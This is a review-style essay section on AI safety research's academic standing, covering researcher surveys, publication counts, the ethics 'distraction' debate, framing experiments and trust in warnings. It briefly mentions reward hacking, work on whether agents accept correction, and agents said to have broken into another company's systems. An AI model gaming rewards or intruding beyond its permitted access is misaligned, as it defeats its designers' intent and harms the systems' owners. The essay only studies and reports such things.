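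### Criticism of the AI Impacts surveys

Newspapers paid less attention to AI Impacts' question about priorities than to its finding that the median researcher saw a 5 per cent chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, several researchers objected to how AI Impacts obtained this number. Tom Dietterich, who had won one of the Future of Life Institute's safety grants in 2015, declined to take part in the survey. He said many questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some required people to assume machines would eventually outperform humans at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction.

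Margaret Mitchell, whom Google fired from its ethics team in 2021, pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main AI ethics conferences. Others noted that AI Impacts received money from donors in the effective altruism movement.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answered most of this in the FAQ. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so worried researchers had little more reason than others to reply. About 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end of the survey. Grace also separately examined respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects of machines smarter than humans. Their median estimate was also 5 per cent, so a committed minority probably did not produce the result.

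This is a good answer to the charge of biased participation, but it hardly addresses Dietterich's complaint. People who have barely thought about a question may be especially likely to give a small round number when asked for a percentage. An experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute suggests how much the format can matter. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), respondents' median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent when they answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the odds of a lightning strike.

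AI Impacts replies that this effect has appeared only once, and that someone who thought the risk was tiny would have entered 0 or 1 per cent instead of 5. Many of its respondents also gave 10 per cent or more. It concedes that experts' forecasts are inconsistent and unreliable, and that some people who gave high numbers may have been thinking of disasters other than extinction.

These objections mostly don't apply to the question about safety research, because respondents didn't have to estimate a probability or assume anything about future machines. It is therefore a better measure of the field's standing than the well-known 5 per cent figure. Its main weakness is that about 85 per cent of the people AI Impacts invited did not reply. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum post about the results, estimated that AI Impacts had paid participants $138,000 in total, and suggested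 inviting a random 4,000 researchers and offering them more, perhaps $100 each. A smaller sample with a much higher response rate might well have been more reliable.

The London survey has the same problem to a greater degree, and its team did not pay respondents. Grace ran the AI Impacts survey again in 2024, but in mid-2026 the FAQ still listed the results as "coming soon", so there is no comparable measure of researchers' opinions after 2023.

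### What researchers publish

People who approve of safety research in a survey may not do any themselves. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 102,329 papers published at 12 conferences from 2020 to 2025. They searched for keywords typical of safety and ethics, then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers. This left 2,874 papers on safety, 2,959 on ethics and 609 with keywords from both. Safety papers, including those 609, made up about 3.4 per cent of all the papers collected.

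That is a small share but a large number of papers, and most of the conferences were general ones. The figures pool all the years, so they don't show whether the share was rising. They also leave out rejected papers, so they can't show whether reviewers judged safety papers more harshly than others. Acceptance rates by subject would measure standing more directly.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, found that the number of safety papers had grown since 2016. They searched two large databases of mostly peer-reviewed work up to November 2023, followed references from 11 influential papers, and kept 383 of the nearly 2,800 papers they found. They attribute part of the growth to the spread of deep learning. AI research as a whole was also expanding quickly, so safety papers did not necessarily make up a larger share of it.

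Their review shows that much of this work had little to do with extinction. Of eight kinds of risk, the most common was noise and outliers, such as an image classifier that fails when pictures are blurred or some of its training examples have the wrong labels. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which includes whether an AI agent would let people correct it. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh therefore see safety research as a continuation of ordinary engineering. They worry that tying it to extinction could exclude researchers with other motives, mislead the public about the field and lead people who reject the forecasts to resist safety measures.

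Their method partly guaranteed this finding. They searched for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" picks up many papers on noisy data. They also left out most preprints and the online forums where people have discussed extinction for years. With a narrower definition of safety, the field would look smaller and much less conventional. Still, the review shows that a researcher could publish on AI safety without persuading any peer reviewer that AI might kill everyone.

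### Posts, prizes and official roles

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are among the most honoured scientists to have warned that AI could cause human extinction, but they won their prizes for making AI more capable. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun, who dismisses the danger. Hinton won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for early work on neural networks, and Demis Hassabis shared another that year for predicting the shapes of proteins. These honours have made the scientists' warnings more prominent, but they don't show that any prize committee valued safety research.

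An official role is better evidence, at least of what governments think. After the 2023 summit in Britain, governments asked Bengio to chair the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science of AI's risks. About 100 experts contributed to the first full edition in January 2025, and 30 countries nominated advisers. The report covers bias and privacy as well as loss of control, so contributors did not have to accept the argument that AI could cause extinction. The governments also chose a chair known for deep learning rather than a career safety researcher.

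Growth in safety jobs is harder to interpret as a sign of academic standing, because much of it has been at nonprofits, companies and government institutes, which can hire safety researchers whatever university departments think of the subject. Permanent university posts would be better evidence, because a department that creates one may be committing itself for decades.

### Why standing rose

In the AI Impacts surveys, researchers' support for more safety research had already reached 68 per cent by August 2022, before ChatGPT, the 2023 statements and Hinton's public change of mind. Those events therefore cannot explain this majority support, though they may have affected politicians and newspapers.

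Earlier warnings might explain it. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Musk's remarks date from 2014, and many leading researchers signed the open letter of January 2015. But the first survey took place in 2016, so no measurement predates these warnings. The 49 per cent may already reflect some of their effect, and some may have come later.

Another possible cause is that safety became easier to study. Roytburg and Miller describe how the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned philosophical worries into a technical agenda. One of its five problems was reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. A student could build an example, measure it and publish the result. Researchers who thought superintelligence was centuries away might still have come to respect such work.

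Progress in AI must also have made some of the problems harder to ignore, but its effect was not immediate. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, little more than a year apart, researchers' median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people became 13 years earlier, moving from 2060 to 2047. Yet support for more safety research hardly changed, and the share who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10 per cent chance fell from 48 to 38 per cent. AI Impacts had invited authors from four more publications in 2023, but found their opinions similar to the others'. Neither ChatGPT nor the public warnings of that year seem to have made researchers as a group more afraid.

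More capable systems seem to have had a greater effect later. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 prominent researchers from leading companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. They expected AI agents to become steadily better at coding and mathematics until the agents could develop AI themselves. That expectation follows closely from what the systems were already doing. But the 25 researchers were selected and do not represent the whole profession, and nobody had asked them the same questions before the systems improved.

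Prominent scientists probably helped the field's standing most among people outside the profession. Thirty governments nominated advisers to a report chaired by one such scientist, and they would have been unlikely to do so for an unknown graduate student, however good the student's arguments. Among researchers, the evidence better fits a gradual change in which early warnings drew attention to safety and technical progress gave people something to study.

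### The charge of distraction

Many researchers in AI ethics think talk of extinction takes attention and money away from present harms such as bias and surveillance. Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo argued in *Nature* in 2016, six years before ChatGPT, that fears about AI's future were drawing attention away from its existing effects. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* made a similar point about stories of superintelligence.

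The dispute became much more public in 2023. In June, a *Nature* editorial called for people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, a reply that defends attention to both kinds of risk). That month, Timnit Gebru told a human rights conference that the people warning of extinction were often the ones putting money into AI companies. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued in *Scientific American* that too many AI publications came from corporate laboratories or from academic groups with disproportionate industry funding.

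Others have made the charge for different reasons. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee said that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyber-attacks and disinformation. The article adds an objection from poorer countries, that rich countries' talk of extinction encourages investment at poorer countries' expense while "remaining ignorant of actual suffering".

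Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, also wanted people to concentrate on current problems, though he and Gebru agreed about little else. Critics like Gebru want companies such as Meta to answer for the harm their products do, whereas Meta had a commercial interest in avoiding rules based on what future models might do.

Some safety researchers complain in turn that calls for justice or inclusivity are too vague to build into a machine-learning system, according to Roytburg and Miller. Safety and ethics researchers also seldom work together. Among authors with at least two papers in Roytburg and Miller's collection, 83 per cent of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. More than 85 per cent of the connections between the two fields came from 5 per cent of the papers.

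The separation between the groups may not reflect hostility, since researchers mostly write papers with people who study the same thing. It would be more striking if it were much greater than the separation between, say, computer vision and translation. Just over half of the researchers with two or more papers had used keywords from both sides, so the two sides overlap more in their ideas than in their collaborators.

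In a 2024 study of AI safety as a social group, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues described a community held together by research, online forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions. They argued that these activities reinforce one another, because the same networks recruit people, shape their moral beliefs and produce the knowledge that supports those beliefs. O'Donovan and colleagues cite this work when they say that AI safety has put speculative risks ahead of immediate ones.

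This is a plausible account of how a small movement became influential, and it fits the concentration of the movement's funding among a few donors. However, many academic fields have their own conferences, prizes and shared convictions. A close community may be more likely to overlook its mistakes, but this does not show that its conclusions are wrong or that ethics researchers lost grants because of it.

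Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the distraction argument step by step in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. In their version, talk of extinction increases investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, and shifts companies' and politicians' attention to the future, and these effects hinder efforts to address present harms.

They found no evidence for the first step. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the growing worry about extinction, and they add that extra money could pay for work on both present and future risks. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, so they have a stake in the dispute. Their objection is still good, because the critics assume an effect on investment that nobody has measured. It leaves the critics' case unproved, but it doesn't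 show that no distraction took place.

### The Hoes and Gilardi experiments

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the charge with three online experiments in 2024. They recruited different participants for each: 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third.

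Each participant in the main groups read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to human survival, another about its present harms and a third about its benefits, while a control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in tone. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, the likelihood of those outcomes within ten years, or the size of their impact. In the third experiment, they rated all three.

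The table gives the main effects of reading the extinction headlines. The adjusted P value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines did nothing, corrected for the number of effects Hoes and Gilardi tested.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
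| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction but did not consistently make them less worried about anything else. In the third experiment, participants still thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

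In one contrary result, from the second experiment, people who had read the extinction headlines expected immediate harms to have a smaller impact, by almost half a point on a ten-point scale. The difference just missed the usual threshold for significance after the correction. The larger third experiment found no such drop. Based on its published figures, the true effect was probably between −0.2 and +0.4 points, so a fall as large as the second experiment's is unlikely, at least among Americans.

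The experiments lasted minutes, whereas newspaper readers have seen such headlines for years. Long exposure could have a different effect, or the effect could wear off as people get used to the headlines.

Some commentators have overstated the result. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, treats it as proof that the claim about distraction "simply is not true". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) is more careful. It accepts that the finding counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes herself was fairly cautious, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

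### Whether ethics research lost money

Even if people can worry about both bias and extinction, a foundation has to divide its money between them. Its staff might remain as concerned about bias as before and still give the money to safety. They might also receive a larger budget because of the extinction warnings and increase both kinds of grant. Surveys of the public can't show which of these has happened.

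Finding out would require records from funders that support both AI safety and AI ethics, covering several years before and after the spring of 2023. Rejected applications would matter as much as grants, since ethics grants could fall simply because fewer people applied. There seems to be no published count of AI ethics grants comparable to Manifund's list for safety, so nobody can say with confidence which field received more.

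The existing evidence is mixed. Most private money for safety has come from donors who were choosing between AI risk and causes such as malaria or farm animals. If they had never heard of extinction from AI, they would probably have given much of that money to those causes rather than to research on bias. But the National Science Foundation's 2015 call for proposals came with no new money, so any grant money it shifted to safety could have come partly from ethics research.

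In 2025, British ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and dropped bias from its priorities, which was the clearest loss for a subject associated with AI ethics. Warnings of extinction are an unlikely cause, because the same decision removed the word "safety" from the institute's name.

Roytburg and Miller found slightly more papers on AI ethics than on AI safety at 12 conferences, although two of those conferences specialise in ethics. Warnings of extinction had evidently not driven ethics out of academic AI, but ethics research might have grown faster without them.

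### Warnings that do not seem to come true

Some people fear that safety researchers will lose the trust they have gained as time passes without the catastrophe they warn of. In ten studies with 5,342 people, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024, *Crying wolf*) found that would-be warners share this fear, expecting others to call them alarmist and blame them for wasting money if the danger does not materialise. In one study, 500 authors from leading machine-learning conferences expected more criticism for warning about an unlikely but severe AI risk than about a likely, moderate one.

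They seem right to worry. In another of the studies, judges and lawyers thought a decision to warn was less justified if the harm had not occurred, even though the warner could not have known that in advance. This is unfair to people who warn of unlikely events. Someone who warns of ten unrelated dangers, and correctly gives each a 5 per cent chance, has about a 60 per cent chance of seeing none of them occur.

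These studies mostly used hypothetical situations, so they show how trust could erode, not that it has. There is little direct evidence about AI from 2025 and 2026. In a July 2023 poll of 1,001 American voters, 70 per cent agreed with the extinction statement, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). In the *Politico* poll of September 2026, 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The questions were too different to reveal a trend, but three years of warnings had clearly not led most Americans to dismiss the danger. Neither poll asked whether people trusted the scientists giving the warnings.

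The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* argues that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public action, and that people respond more to nearer harms such as losing their jobs. It suggests that people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to relate extinction to their own lives. Both reasons would have applied to the first warning people heard, so this explanation does not depend on fatigue with false alarms.

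Impatience is easier to find among researchers. In the London survey, 5.1 per cent named hype as their greatest worry, more than named existential risk. Most hype consists of promises, but one respondent complained about people who see AI as evil, "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie". Respondents who worked for companies were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. The team has run only one such survey, so its results cannot show whether this irritation is growing.

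*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) puts the case for disbelief more strongly. It argues that 60 years after the mathematician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion, none of the preconditions had appeared, including self-improving AI and AI that strategically pursues its own goals. By late 2026 this claim was already dated, because AI agents were doing a growing share of the leading laboratories' research and OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems. A sceptic can fairly reply that this is still a long way from extinction, but these events make the past year a poor test of how people react when predicted dangers do not appear.

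Warnings with dates, such as Hinton's about radiologists, provide a better test. Dario Amodei's prediction about entry-level office jobs covers the period to about 2030. The extinction statement of 2023 gave neither a date nor a probability, so its signatories can't be proved wrong simply because a particular year has passed. Leaving out the probability may still reduce trust in them somewhat, because Caviola and colleagues found that people were more forgiving of a false alarm when the person who raised it had said how likely the danger was.
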